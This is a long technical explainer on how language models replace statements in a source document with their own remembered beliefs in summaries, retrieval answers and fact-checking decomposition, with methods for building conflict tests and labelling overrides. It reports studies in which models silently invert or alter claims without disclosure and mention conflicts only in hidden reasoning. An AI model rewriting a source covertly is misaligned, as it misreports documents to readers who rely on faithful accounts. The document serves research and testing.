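# When language models override the source text with what they already believe, in summarisation and fact-checking pipelines

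## What it means for a model to override its source

A large language model learns from a huge body of text to predict how a text continues. People use such models to summarise documents, answer questions about them and split them into separate claims for checking. The output should report what is in the document, but sometimes it reports what the model learned in training instead. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student's text that describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period. When a user asks a model to summarise the text, the summary describes him as a philosopher of ancient China's Spring and Autumn period.

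The summary is right about Confucius but misreports what the student wrote, so a teacher who marked from it would give credit for knowledge the student doesn't have. An override is an output like this one, which replaces a statement in the source with the model's own belief. "Belief" here means the model's closed-book answer, the one it gives when asked the question without the source text. The term doesn't imply that the model has an inner life.

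### Faithfulness and factuality

In the Confucius case, faithfulness and factuality conflict. An output is faithful if it agrees with the source text, whether or not the source is right, and factual if it is true, regardless of the source. The table sorts the outcomes for a single statement by whether the source is right about it and whether the output is.

| | Output is true | Output is false |
|---|---|---|
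| **Source is true** | Faithful report. The essay has a Chinese Confucius and so does the summary. | Ordinary error. The essay has a Chinese Confucius and the summary an American one. An override lands here if the model's memory is wrong or out of date. |
| **Source is false** | Override. The essay has an American Confucius and the summary a Chinese one. | Usually a faithful report of a mistake. Both have an American Confucius. |

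Li and colleagues call the lower-left cell harmful factuality, and note that most earlier research dealt with the opposite corner, where a model turns a true source into a false output. Overrides can fall in that corner too. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, mention that Argentina's footballers were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. Suppose a model that finished training before the final summarises a report of Spain's win and names Argentina as the reigning champions. It has overridden its source, just like the model that corrected the student, but this time the source was right. The lower-right cell also needs some care, because it would include a summary that made Confucius Japanese, which would be neither true nor faithful.

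A model overrides its source only when its output contradicts the source, and a source can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write R ⊨ c when a reference text R gives sufficient evidence for a claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c when R contradicts c. Many claims fall under neither. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found such a claim in a summary of a news article about the London mayoral election. The summary gave the year as 2016, which was correct but did not appear in the article. The model had added the year from memory without contradicting the article, so this was not an override.

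The usual labels for unfaithful content do not mark this boundary well. Maynez and colleagues call an error intrinsic if it misuses material from the document and extrinsic if it brings in material from outside. Later authors, including Li and colleagues, use "intrinsic" for anything that contradicts the source. Correcting the essay to call Confucius "Chinese" is intrinsic by the later definition, but it looks extrinsic by the earlier one because the word "Chinese" came from outside the essay.

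Some contradictions are misreadings rather than overrides. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes an article in which a company called TechCorp reports revenue of $2.1 billion, missing analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion, and a summary that says it exceeded them. TechCorp is invented for the example, so a model would have no stored belief about its results to substitute, and the error is a misreading. To call an error an override, one has to show that the replacement matches what the model would have said without the source.

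Open disagreement with the source is a separate case. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, gave models documents whose central claim conflicts with what the models learned, and sorted the summaries into eight behaviours. They accept two as faithful: reporting the claim unchanged, and reporting it unchanged with a separate disclaimer. The failures include hedging, where "confirmed" in the source becomes "claims" in the summary, and inserting words such as "debunked". The most severe is what they call silent inversion, where the summary states the opposite of the source without indicating the change. Li and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which the source calls Kilimanjaro the highest mountain in the world and the output answers that Everest, not Kilimanjaro, is the highest. A reader can see that Kilimanjaro came up, but not that the source made the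 claim. Li and colleagues count such outputs separately from harmful factuality.

Much of the literature calls all of this "hallucination", which is a reason to use the word sparingly. Liu and colleagues imagine a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model in their example replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but a researcher in general question answering might not, because it is true.

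### Memory against context

The knowledge a model acquires in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The standard term for this is parametric knowledge (Augenstein, 2025, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*), or "memory" for short. Context is everything the model receives through the prompt, including the source text. A context-memory conflict occurs when the source text contradicts the model's parametric knowledge.

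Fouilhé and colleagues study a minimal case taken from earlier work. The prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. A model that answers "London" is following the context, and one that answers "Warsaw" is relying on memory. Context and memory conflict only if the model has learned a different answer from the one in the text. Fouilhé and colleagues also asked their models for facts without a misleading statement first, and some of the smaller ones could not name a single author in a set of questions about books. When such a model repeats a false author from its prompt, there is no conflict, because it had no answer of its own. An auditor who counts this as good behaviour will overrate the model.

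A conflict between the source and what a model already believes does not always lead to an override. How often it does varies widely, even for the same model and fact. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rewording the question could change the share of answers from memory by tens of percentage points. They tested short questions, so the size of the effect may differ for summaries.

The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of conflict, of which only context-memory conflict is the subject here. Inter-context conflict arises when parts of the context contradict each other, as when two retrieved documents give different dates. Intra-memory conflict arises when a model's parametric knowledge is inconsistent, so that it answers the same question differently when the wording changes. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces intra-memory conflict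 mainly to conflicting information in the training data. It also notes that people have some control over context-memory conflict that they lack over intra-memory conflict, because they can change the context.

Xu and colleagues name two main causes of conflict between a source and what a model learned in training. One is time, because the world changes after training ends and the model's weights do not. The other is misinformation, which may enter the context by accident or because somebody planted it. These causes call for opposite responses from anyone building a pipeline. The model should follow the source when its own memory is out of date, but when the source contains a planted falsehood, a reader who wants facts would prefer the model to rely on its memory.

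### Three settings

Summarising is the simplest setting in which a model can override its source. The source text is in the prompt, and the output should convey it in fewer words. Rephrasing is the same task without the shortening. Because a summary is expected to leave out most of its source, a reader of the summary can't tell whether the model dropped a missing statement for brevity or replaced it with something it already believed. How often models make such replacements depends on the model, the kind of document and how the replacements are counted.

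The second setting is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection for passages relevant to a question, places them in the prompt and has the model answer from them. Augenstein says this is meant to make up for incomplete or outdated parametric knowledge without retraining the model. An override defeats that purpose when the model has a fact wrong, which is when retrieval is most useful. Such overrides may be uncommon in practice, however. Augenstein reports that her group compared passages from real searches with the artificial ones common in research, and found that knowledge conflicts were rare in the real passages. Rates from artificial tests therefore measure what a model does when there is a conflict, but are of little use for estimating how often a working system will encounter one.

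The third setting is fact-checking pipelines. Long texts mix true and false statements, often within one sentence, so a single verdict on the whole text is of little use. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits a text into atomic claims, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and checks each claim against a knowledge source, here Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that the source supports. ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies. Such methods are called decompose-then-verify, and the model that splits the text is called the decomposer.

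Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, argues that the decomposer is itself a language model with parametric knowledge, although most users treat the splitting as clerical work. Yen calls an override at this step DI-CC. Suppose a biography yields ten claims, nine of them true and one with the wrong birth year. The correct score is 90%. If the decomposer writes down the right birth year instead, the checker finds ten supported claims and reports 100%, missing the biography's error. Yen raises this possibility but did not measure its effect on scores.

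### The machinery

Methods for detecting and reducing overrides refer to a few parts of a language model. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Yen studied, has 28 layers. Within each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, for instance from "London" in the prompt to the place where the answer is due. After the last layer the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The formula

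p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where z(i) is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, turns these scores into probabilities. Only differences between logits matter: if "Warsaw" has a logit 2 higher than "London", it is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. The system then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the whole procedure for the next.

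A model overrides a name or a date at a particular token, where it gives the remembered word a higher probability than the word in the source. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the activations after each layer into token probabilities and found that the probabilities of the remembered capital and the stated one separated decisively only in the second half of the network. Because of findings like this, some researchers look for overrides inside the model with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input, and others try to intervene on single attention heads.

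A natural language inference (NLI) model is a classifier that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. When the premise is the source text and the hypothesis is a sentence of the output, the model tests only whether the sentence is faithful to the source. Valjakka and colleagues point out that it cannot distinguish unsupported claims that are true from those that are false.

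The usual score for a detector is the AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen override above a randomly chosen case without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Why the failure is easy to miss

Most checks on a model's output compare it with facts about the world. A reader who knows a little Chinese history finds nothing to correct in the summary of the student's essay. An automatic fact-checker also misses the override. It looks up Confucius in Wikipedia, finds that he was Chinese and marks the claim as supported, but it would mark the faithful summary as false. A team that tunes its summariser against such a checker will unknowingly reward overrides.

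Comparing the output with the source reveals an override only if the source contradicts the model's beliefs. When they agree, copying and reciting from memory give the same result. Zahraei and colleagues reviewed the existing benchmarks for faithful summarising and found that all of them use benign sources, so a model can get a top score even if it rewrites documents that contradict its beliefs. Their own test uses pairs of documents that are alike except that one makes a claim that matches the model's beliefs and the other makes the opposite claim. When asked only to summarise, the models faithfully reported nearly all of the documents that matched their beliefs, and every model did worse on those that contradicted them.

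Reading the model's written reasoning is not a reliable safeguard either. When Zahraei and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o reason step by step before summarising, its most common failure was to discuss the document's structure and style without mentioning that the claim was false, and then change the claim.

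## Deciding whether the output should follow the source or the facts

Overriding the source is a fault only if the task requires the output to follow the source. The teacher who marks the essay on Confucius needs a summary that keeps the mistake, but a student who asks the same model to correct the essay before handing it in wants the mistake fixed. Anyone who builds or audits a pipeline therefore has to decide first what the output should contain when the source is wrong, because otherwise they can't tell which test outputs are failures.

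### Three policies for a false statement

When the source contains a false statement, a model can reproduce it, correct it silently, or reproduce it and flag the error.

Following the source makes sense when the reader wants to know what the document says and someone else will judge whether it is true. Suppose a witness says a meeting took place on the opening day of the London Olympics, "in August 2012". The Games opened on 27 July. A lawyer preparing to cross-examine the witness needs to know about that mistake, and a summary that changed the month to July would hide it. The decomposer in a fact-checking pipeline should also follow its source, because the checker can't find an error that the decomposer has already removed.

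Silent correction suits readers who want the facts and have no interest in the document. An editor who asks a model to clean up a reporter's draft wants "Australia's capital, Sydney" to become "Australia's capital, Canberra", and a note on every slip would slow the work down. The correction is only as good as the model's memory, though. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five recent models 450 factual questions without any source text. GPT-5.5 did best, with 62.0% correct, while DeepSeek V3 got 39.6%. The questions deliberately included many obscure subjects, so these models would do better on Australian cities. But a pipeline that lets a model correct whatever disagrees with its memory will also replace true statements with false ones, and readers won't see where.

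The case for flagging errors is clearest in medicine. Suppose a patient with rheumatoid arthritis receives a hospital letter with instructions to take methotrexate every day. Doctors prescribe the drug weekly for that condition, and daily doses can kill. A summary that repeats "every day" passes on a dangerous instruction, while one that changes it to "every week" hides the possibility that the patient has already taken too much. The next doctor needs to know both the dose in the letter and that it looks wrong. Similarly, when a politician cites a false figure in a speech, readers of a news summary should learn both what the politician said and that it was false.

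Flagging also has a drawback, because a model with an out-of-date memory will flag true statements, such as the report that Spain had beaten Argentina, and a reader who sees many false alarms will stop reading the flags. Still, a mistaken flag does less damage than a mistaken correction because it leaves the source's statement in place, but only if the flag is kept separate from the statement, like the disclaimers that Zahraei and colleagues accepted. In an automated pipeline, the flag also needs its own field, or the next step may treat it as another claim from the source.

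A pipeline can need different policies at different stages. In a fact-checking system, for example, the decomposer might reproduce every claim, and the final report might flag the false ones.

### What OpenAI's rules say, and what models do by default

OpenAI's Model Spec outlines the intended behaviour of the models behind its products (OpenAI, 2025). *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that models should follow a "chain of command" made up of the Spec and any instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even where some people would object to the outcome. OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. Honesty and transparency is another of the Spec's five values.

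These principles are general, but they seem to let whoever writes the instructions largely decide, within OpenAI's limits, how a model handles a false statement in a source. A developer who wants the model to flag false statements should ask for that, because models often don't do it unprompted.

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) measured how often five models mention that a document conflicts with their prior knowledge. They selected 86 questions in health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and had another model write documents arguing for a wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test, which also drew on two older sets of questions, the models had to justify each answer in a few sentences. Only about a third of the justifications mentioned the conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B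 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mentioned it considerably more often in their reasoning than in the answer, so the user would often not have seen it.

Luo and colleagues then embedded the documents in realistic requests, from updating personal notes to drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes requests more often than the other models and, when it did comply, was less likely to flag the error. All five models flagged false documents less often when they were more plausible, catching nearly all of the least plausible but only about a quarter of the most plausible. Readers need more help with plausible errors, since they can spot absurd ones unaided. The models also sometimes flagged a conflict in documents written to support the correct answer, although some of those documents may have contained small errors. The models had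 no system prompt (standing instructions from a developer), so these rates describe their default behaviour, and an explicit request for flags might raise them.

### How the task changes the effect of a conflict

Most research on context-memory conflict uses question answering in which the model is supposed to follow the passage. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026) kept the facts the same and varied the task.

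Sun and colleagues first found out what each model believed. They took questions from existing collections in which a question has two or more acceptable answers, each with a supporting passage. They asked each question in several wordings and counted an answer as a belief only if the model gave it every time and rejected the alternatives. Models tend to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggests, and the repetition reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

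For each belief they prepared three passages. One agreed with the model's belief. The second contradicted it plausibly and was taken from the passages for a competing answer. The third contradicted it implausibly and was produced by GPT-4o, which rewrote the passage that agreed. For example, the model believes that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The plausible contradiction attributes the grooves to the pull of Mars's gravity, and the implausible one to a dance party. They then tested six models on five tasks using these passages. All but the copying task were multiple choice. For the two tasks with a single right answer, the table gives the percentage of correct answers. For retrieval, it gives F1 scores, which penalise both missing and wrong answers.

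| Task | What the model should do | Effect of a contradicting passage |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-free | Copy out the sentence that answers the question | Almost none |
| Contextual | Answer from the passage alone | Every model did worse. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, about 31 points between agreeing and implausible passages. |
| Parametric | Answer from memory and ignore the passage | Every model did worse. GPT-5.2 fell from 89.2% to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and to 71.8% with an implausible one. |
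| Parametric-contextual | Give both answers and explain the conflict | Every model did worse |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Answer from two passages that disagree, with no instruction about which to trust | GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6 when it was implausible |

The contextual and parametric rows show that GPT-5.2 did worse when the passage contradicted its memory, whether it was told to use only the passage or only its memory. Making the instructions stronger or weaker changed the scores, but they were still highest when the passage and memory agreed. An instruction reduces the influence of the source the model is told to ignore but doesn't eliminate it.

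The plausible passages support answers that the original collections accept, so when GPT-5.2 switched to one of those answers, it did not follow the instruction to use memory, but its answer was not necessarily false. The fall to 33.7% is therefore a poor measure of how easily a false passage would change the model's answer. The two sets of passages may also differ in style, because the plausible ones came from the original collections and GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones.

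For someone building a summariser, the most useful result is probably the contrast between copying a passage and answering from it. Both tasks require the model to follow the source, but conflict between the source and the model's beliefs did much harm only in answering, where the model can choose its own words. Summarising, rephrasing and grading are closer to answering. Sun and colleagues found that a model used as a grader could mark an answer wrong for faithfully repeating a false passage. They also found that models relied more on a passage when the prompt repeated it or added a rationale for it.

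### Stubborn models and receptive ones

The task is also relevant to an old disagreement about whether models keep using what they learned in training or readily follow a text that contradicts it. Two studies represent the two sides.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer in a passage with another name. A passage about the First World War now said that the United States declared war on Taiwan, and the model still answered "Germany". They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio,

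M = p(original) / (p(original) + p(substitute)),

where p(original) is the share of answers that repeat the old name and p(substitute) the share that give the new one. The ratio leaves out every other answer. If a model gives the old name 20 times in 100, the new one 60 times and something else 20 times, M is 20/80, or 25%.

The study mainly used versions of T5, an early language model, trained further on a set of questions called Natural Questions. One version had a ratio of 29.5% on altered copies of its training questions. On new questions, the ratio was 27.1% if the answer had appeared in training and only 1.5% if it had not. Much of the "memory" in this study was therefore recall of the extra training. The ratio on familiar material also rose from under 15% in the smallest T5, with 60 million parameters, to at least 50% in the largest, with 11 billion.

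Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names made the passages too clumsy to believe. If "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence that also mentions the Washington Monument, the rest of the sentence still points to the old answer. They instead asked ChatGPT to write a new passage supporting the false answer. They used an NLI model to check that the passage supported that answer, and dropped any question on which the tested model's own belief was unstable. The tested model then chose between its remembered answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain".

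When given two such passages and none supporting its memory, ChatGPT still gave its remembered answer in only 3.7% of cases on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works. The other seven models ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%. On a set of true-or-false questions that require several steps of reasoning, the range was 2.6% to 44.9%. When Xie and colleagues gave the same models passages with swapped names, the models often gave their remembered answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2.

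Jeripity Venkata summarises the disagreement with two figures, saying that models answered from memory in about 47% of cases in the earlier study and followed the context in about 96% in the later one. Neither figure is suitable as a general rate in a design document. The 96% matches ChatGPT's result on PopQA, but several other models followed the context less often. The 47% average does not appear in the text or tables of Longpre and colleagues. The nearest figure is 47.5%, the share of answers that were invented in a sample of 40 matching neither the old name nor the new one. The ratios they report range from 1.5% to over 50%, depending on the model and how familiar the question was.

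### Do three regimes explain the difference?

Jeripity Venkata (May 2026) argues that the studies disagree because they put models in three different situations, or regimes. On this account, when a model sees one document and nothing else, the quality of the document matters most. When the model also has a remembered answer to draw on, the strength of that memory matters most. When the instructions name the source to trust, the instructions matter most.

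The tests used the 450 PopQA questions mentioned above, divided into three equal groups by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page gets. Page views are a proxy for how often the subject appeared in the models' training data. Each question came with one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, and the whole study used 9,970 calls to them.

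When only the false sentence came before the question, Claude followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Results were nearly the same for obscure and famous subjects, except with Llama, which followed the sentence 94.7% of the time for obscure subjects and 72.0% for famous ones. This fits the claim that strength of memory matters little here, but the study never varied document quality, so it doesn't show that quality matters more.

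Two other studies give better evidence on that point. Xie and colleagues compared swapped and freshly written passages on the same models. Fouilhé and colleagues found that all 31 of their models were more likely to give the false answer after a coherent passage of about 120 tokens than after a bare statement, with a median rise in probability of 0.19. Other factors can have larger effects. In Qwen3-14B, changing the question from a question-and-answer format to a sentence starting "Of course" shifted the use of memory by 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, a small model, 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%, though similar filler had the opposite effect on some other models. The form of the false claim also matters. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models and found that commands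 ("Remember that London is the capital of France") and appeals to authority influenced the answers more than reports of somebody's belief.

The models in the 2021 study may instead have relied on memory because of how they were trained. Longpre and colleagues found that their T5 models relied more on memory when the passages in their training had been less relevant. A model that has often seen useless passages learns to ignore them. Today's chat models were trained very differently, so the gap between the two studies can't be due to the quality of the passages alone.

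In the second regime, Jeripity Venkata put the model's own answer in an earlier turn, then told it that a new source disagreed and asked again. Claude's rate of following the false sentence fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%. The subject's fame now made a difference. Claude switched for 95.3% of obscure subjects and 71.7% of famous ones, and Llama for 84.6% and 53.8%, while Gemini barely changed, at 96.0% and 94.5%. The paper's safety discussion gives GPT-5.5's rate for famous subjects as 94.6%, but that is its rate for obscure ones, and the results table gives 71.0% for famous ones. The effect of fame is fairly convincing for four of the five models, although a model that defends its earlier answer may be trying to stay consistent with the conversation rather than drawing on a stronger memory.

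The paper also cites a supposed contradiction as evidence, between "Augenstein et al." and Xie and colleagues over one source versus several. The Augenstein reference leads to the paper by Xie and colleagues, so the contrast is between two experiments in one study. In the second experiment, the models saw one passage supporting their remembered answer and one contradicting it, and chose the remembered answer between 43.0% and 65.4% of the time on PopQA. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the preference for memory is modest with one passage on each side, and ChatGPT, at 43.0%, shows none. With two passages on each side, the preference was clearer, at 63.3% for ChatGPT and 75.4% for GPT-4.

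Changing the instruction had the largest effect in the study. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models either to answer only from the document or to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. With the first instruction, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time. With the second, GPT-5.5 followed it in 6.1% of cases, Claude in 7.6%, Gemini in 11.8%, Llama in 50.6% and DeepSeek in 70.8%. Developers who rely on such an instruction should therefore test it on the model they will use.

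The perfect obedience to "use only the document" in the three-regimes study looks hard to reconcile with the 31 points that GPT-5.2 lost on a similar instruction in Sun and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models and different documents. In the three-regimes study, the document was a single sentence that stated the answer, so the model had little to do but copy it, and Sun and colleagues also found almost no effect when the task was copying. If the policy is to reproduce the source, having the model quote the relevant sentences is probably safer than having it paraphrase them.

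## Building test passages and labelling overrides

Ordinary documents mostly agree with what a model already believes, so a tester has to create or find the disagreement. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model about the facts in the source without showing it the source, and record its closed-book answers.
2. Alter the source so that it disagrees with one of those answers, or find a document that already does.
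3. Run the task on this source with the prompt and settings of the real pipeline. If the source has an unaltered version, run the task on that too, to see what the model does when there is no conflict.
4. Label each output according to whether it follows the source, the closed-book answer, both or neither.

### Collecting the model's beliefs

Testers often assume, without checking, that the model knows whatever the original passage says. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) points out that an altered passage is sure to conflict with memory only where the model knew the original fact. Otherwise, the model may already believe the altered version. If a tester changes the date of a battle from 1403 to 1405, a model that wrongly remembers 1405 will repeat that date from memory and appear faithful to the passage.

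*ReCon* (2026) builds a separate test set for each model. It draws on ConflictBank, which pairs each question with one document supporting the correct answer and three contradicting it. Each model first answers the question without a document. If the answer is right, the test uses the contradicting documents to create a conflict, and if it is wrong, the test uses the supporting document. A test should include both cases, because a pipeline can encounter false sources as well as true ones that contradict the model's memory.

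A single closed-book answer is weak evidence that a model holds a belief. Sun and colleagues counted an answer as a belief only if the model gave it for every wording of the question, and they describe the beliefs they collected as a conservative lower bound. This strict filter leaves fewer test cases and probably selects the firmest beliefs, so it may produce higher override rates than a looser filter would.

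### Changing a name or a year

The most common way to create a conflict is to swap a name. NQ-Swap comes from the method of Longpre and colleagues, which starts with questions whose passages contain the answer and selects those whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number. A program then replaces every occurrence of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type, drawn at random from the dataset. In one altered passage, the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter.

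Replacing the answer in a passage with a random name takes little effort, and the tester knows exactly which words have changed. But the new passage can read oddly. When Longpre and colleagues graded samples of 80 to 100 passages by hand, the answer fit grammatically in 84% of the swapped passages and 98% of the originals. A human reader picked out the intended answer in 82% of the swapped passages and 91% of the originals. Some of a model's errors on swapped passages are therefore due to flaws in the passages.

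As a control, Longpre and colleagues also replaced the answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". This creates no conflict, yet their T5 model gave neither name at least 15% of the time on questions it had answered correctly before. A control like this shows how many errors the editing itself causes.

Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, used the same idea to produce 99,094 altered passages. Their program rejects a new name if it already occurs in the passage or is much longer or shorter than the old one. It still changed the actor David Soul's birthplace from "Chicago, Illinois" to "Amritsar, Illinois", and the Chicago White Sox to the Amritsar White Sox. As the team's new name shows, replacing a name everywhere can change facts that the tester meant to leave alone.

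Years are easier to change cleanly, because any other year fits the grammar. Yen had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write biographies of 191 well-known people from memory, then shifted a year in each of the 176 that contained one. The model had supplied the original year, so the altered one very likely contradicts its memory. But the method covers only dates, and a shifted year can clash with an age or another date elsewhere in the text. Biographies the model wrote are also easier material than most documents users submit.

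Li and colleagues wanted to control how far a replacement strays from the original. Their "soft" method uses BERT, an older language model that represents words as vectors (lists of numbers), with related words close together. It takes the vector v of a name, averaging over the tokens if there are several, and adds random noise:

v̂ = v + α · δ, δ ~ N(0, I)

Each component of δ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and α sets the size of the noise. The replacement is the vocabulary word w whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as v̂:

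ê = argmax cos(v̂, Embed(w))

In Li and colleagues' example, "Einstein" might become "Bohr", another theoretical physicist, with α = 0.1, or "Neumann", who worked in related fields, with α = 0.3.

The method is attractive because it is automatic and its strength is adjustable. In the experiments, though, raising α from 0.1 to 0.3 changed the share of corrected names by less than half a percentage point. The replacement is always a single token, so a long name shrinks to one word. The formula can also replace a person's name with a place, or return the original word or a synonym, so a tester should filter the results.

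Their "hard" method gives a model such as GPT-4o the name and its type, and asks for a replacement. The replacement must be of the same type, have similar length and capitalisation, and not be a synonym. One example in the prompt replaces Albert Einstein with Isaac Newton. These replacements can have several words and usually fit the sentence better. But the prompt doesn't include the sentence, so the model can't check whether the replacement makes it false. For example, "physicists such as Einstein" is still accurate if Einstein is replaced with Newton.

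The choice of method affects the result. In summaries, GPT-4o restored 5.35% of the names altered by the soft method and 2.11% of those altered by the hard one. In their baseline condition, Li and colleagues altered every named entity in a text. Changing one fact at a time is a better test of how a model treats a single mistake in an otherwise sound document, because a text that is wrong throughout may look like fiction.

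### Writing a new passage around a false fact

The alternative to editing a passage is to change the fact first and have a model write a passage around it. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test set called ConflictKG this way in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Poland, capital, Warsaw). They replaced the object with a similar one of the same type, then had a language model write one passage from the true triples and one from the altered ones. GPT-4o checked that the triples contradicted each other. In a manual check of 200 of the 4,466 instances, over 99% had a relevant passage, a valid conflict and agreement with the triples.

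Generated passages read naturally and contain no details that point to the old answer unless the writing model adds some. The true passage is a good control because the same kind of model wrote it from the same instructions. However, coherent passages are more persuasive than bare statements, and the size of this effect varies widely. Across the models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, the probability of the false answer rose by between 0.01 and 0.57. Override rates from generated passages are therefore not comparable with those from passages with swapped names.

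Two features of ConflictKG complicate its use for measuring overrides. The writer is told to make the passage harder to understand, if suitable by adding background knowledge or causal reasoning, so a wrong answer may be a misreading rather than an override. The passages also contradict Wikidata, with no check that the tested model believes what Wikidata states. A tester can fix the second problem by adding the closed-book step.

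### Using real documents that disagree with the model

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) used unaltered documents and selected questions on which the model's memory was wrong. They first collected the model's closed-book answers and discarded the correct ones. They then used an NLI model to discard answers that the document supported, such as a vaguer version of the correct one. For Llama2-7B, a small open model, the first filter reduced 12,836 items from Natural Questions to 7,219, and the second reduced them to 6,916. They then asked the remaining questions again with the document in the prompt. The model could change to the correct answer, keep its old one or change to a different wrong one.

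Across six sets of questions, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B kept the old answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. The documents are real and the conflicts arise naturally, so this is good evidence about retrieval systems with trustworthy sources. It is weaker evidence about a model that is right and reads a false document, because a model's wrong answer may be a guess that it gives up more easily than a well-known fact. Real conflicts also become rarer as models learn more. GPT-3.5 Turbo had conflicts on only 766 of 7,785 trivia questions from TriviaQA. A tester would need recent or specialised documents to find enough conflicts for current models.

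Kortukov and colleagues found that when a model kept its closed-book answer despite a conflicting document, that answer often appeared in the document. In one example, the question is who the main performer was at the Super Bowl halftime show. According to the document, Coldplay headlined, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests, but the model's closed-book answer is Beyoncé. For Llama2-7B, the closed-book answer appeared in 5% to 28% of all conflicting documents, depending on the dataset, but in 32% to 88% of those where the model kept that answer. Kortukov and colleagues call the influence of a closed-book answer that appears in the document parametric bias.

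One experiment edited the documents to test whether the model kept its old answer because that answer appeared in the text. Adding the old answer after the words "Unrelated text", which a human reader would ignore, raised the share of kept answers on Natural Questions from 1.4% to 12.5%. Masking the old answer wherever it appeared lowered the share to 0.7%, but the share of correct answers did not rise. The model mostly moved to other wrong answers, which suggests that it had trouble reading some of these documents even without the old answer in them. Without the masking test, a tester who sees "Beyoncé" in the output can't tell whether the model recalled the name or picked the wrong one from the page.

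A sensible start for a summariser or decomposer would be to change single years and names in documents from the pipeline's own field, since these changes are easy to trace. Tests on generated passages and real conflicts can then show whether the result depends on the editing.

### Labelling the output

Li and colleagues label an output by searching it for two strings, the original name and its replacement. If both appear, they call the outcome dual presence. If only the replacement appears, the output has kept to the source, which they call faithfulness adherence. If only the original appears, the outcome is harmful factuality, and if neither does, it is entity omission. With O for the output, the rule for harmful factuality is

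(e_orig ∈ O) ∧ (e_pert ∉ O),

where e_orig is the original name and e_pert the replacement. The search is fast and needs no model as a judge.

Yen defines DI-CC by meaning instead. Let R be the source, D the decomposer and c one of its claims, and let I be whatever content c has that R lacks. The claim is a case of DI-CC if

- R does not entail c (R ⊭ c),
- D reproduces I when asked without R, so that I is recoverable closed-book, and
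- I contradicts R.

A claim that contradicts a consistent source can't follow from it, so the third condition already implies the first. Yen lists the first separately because it also applies to a related error, the unsupported elaboration (DI-UE), in which the decomposer adds something from memory on a point the source never addressed. Yen excludes unsupported claims that are not recoverable closed-book, since there is no evidence that they came from memory. Recoverability doesn't prove that a claim came from memory, because a misreading can happen to match the model's belief.

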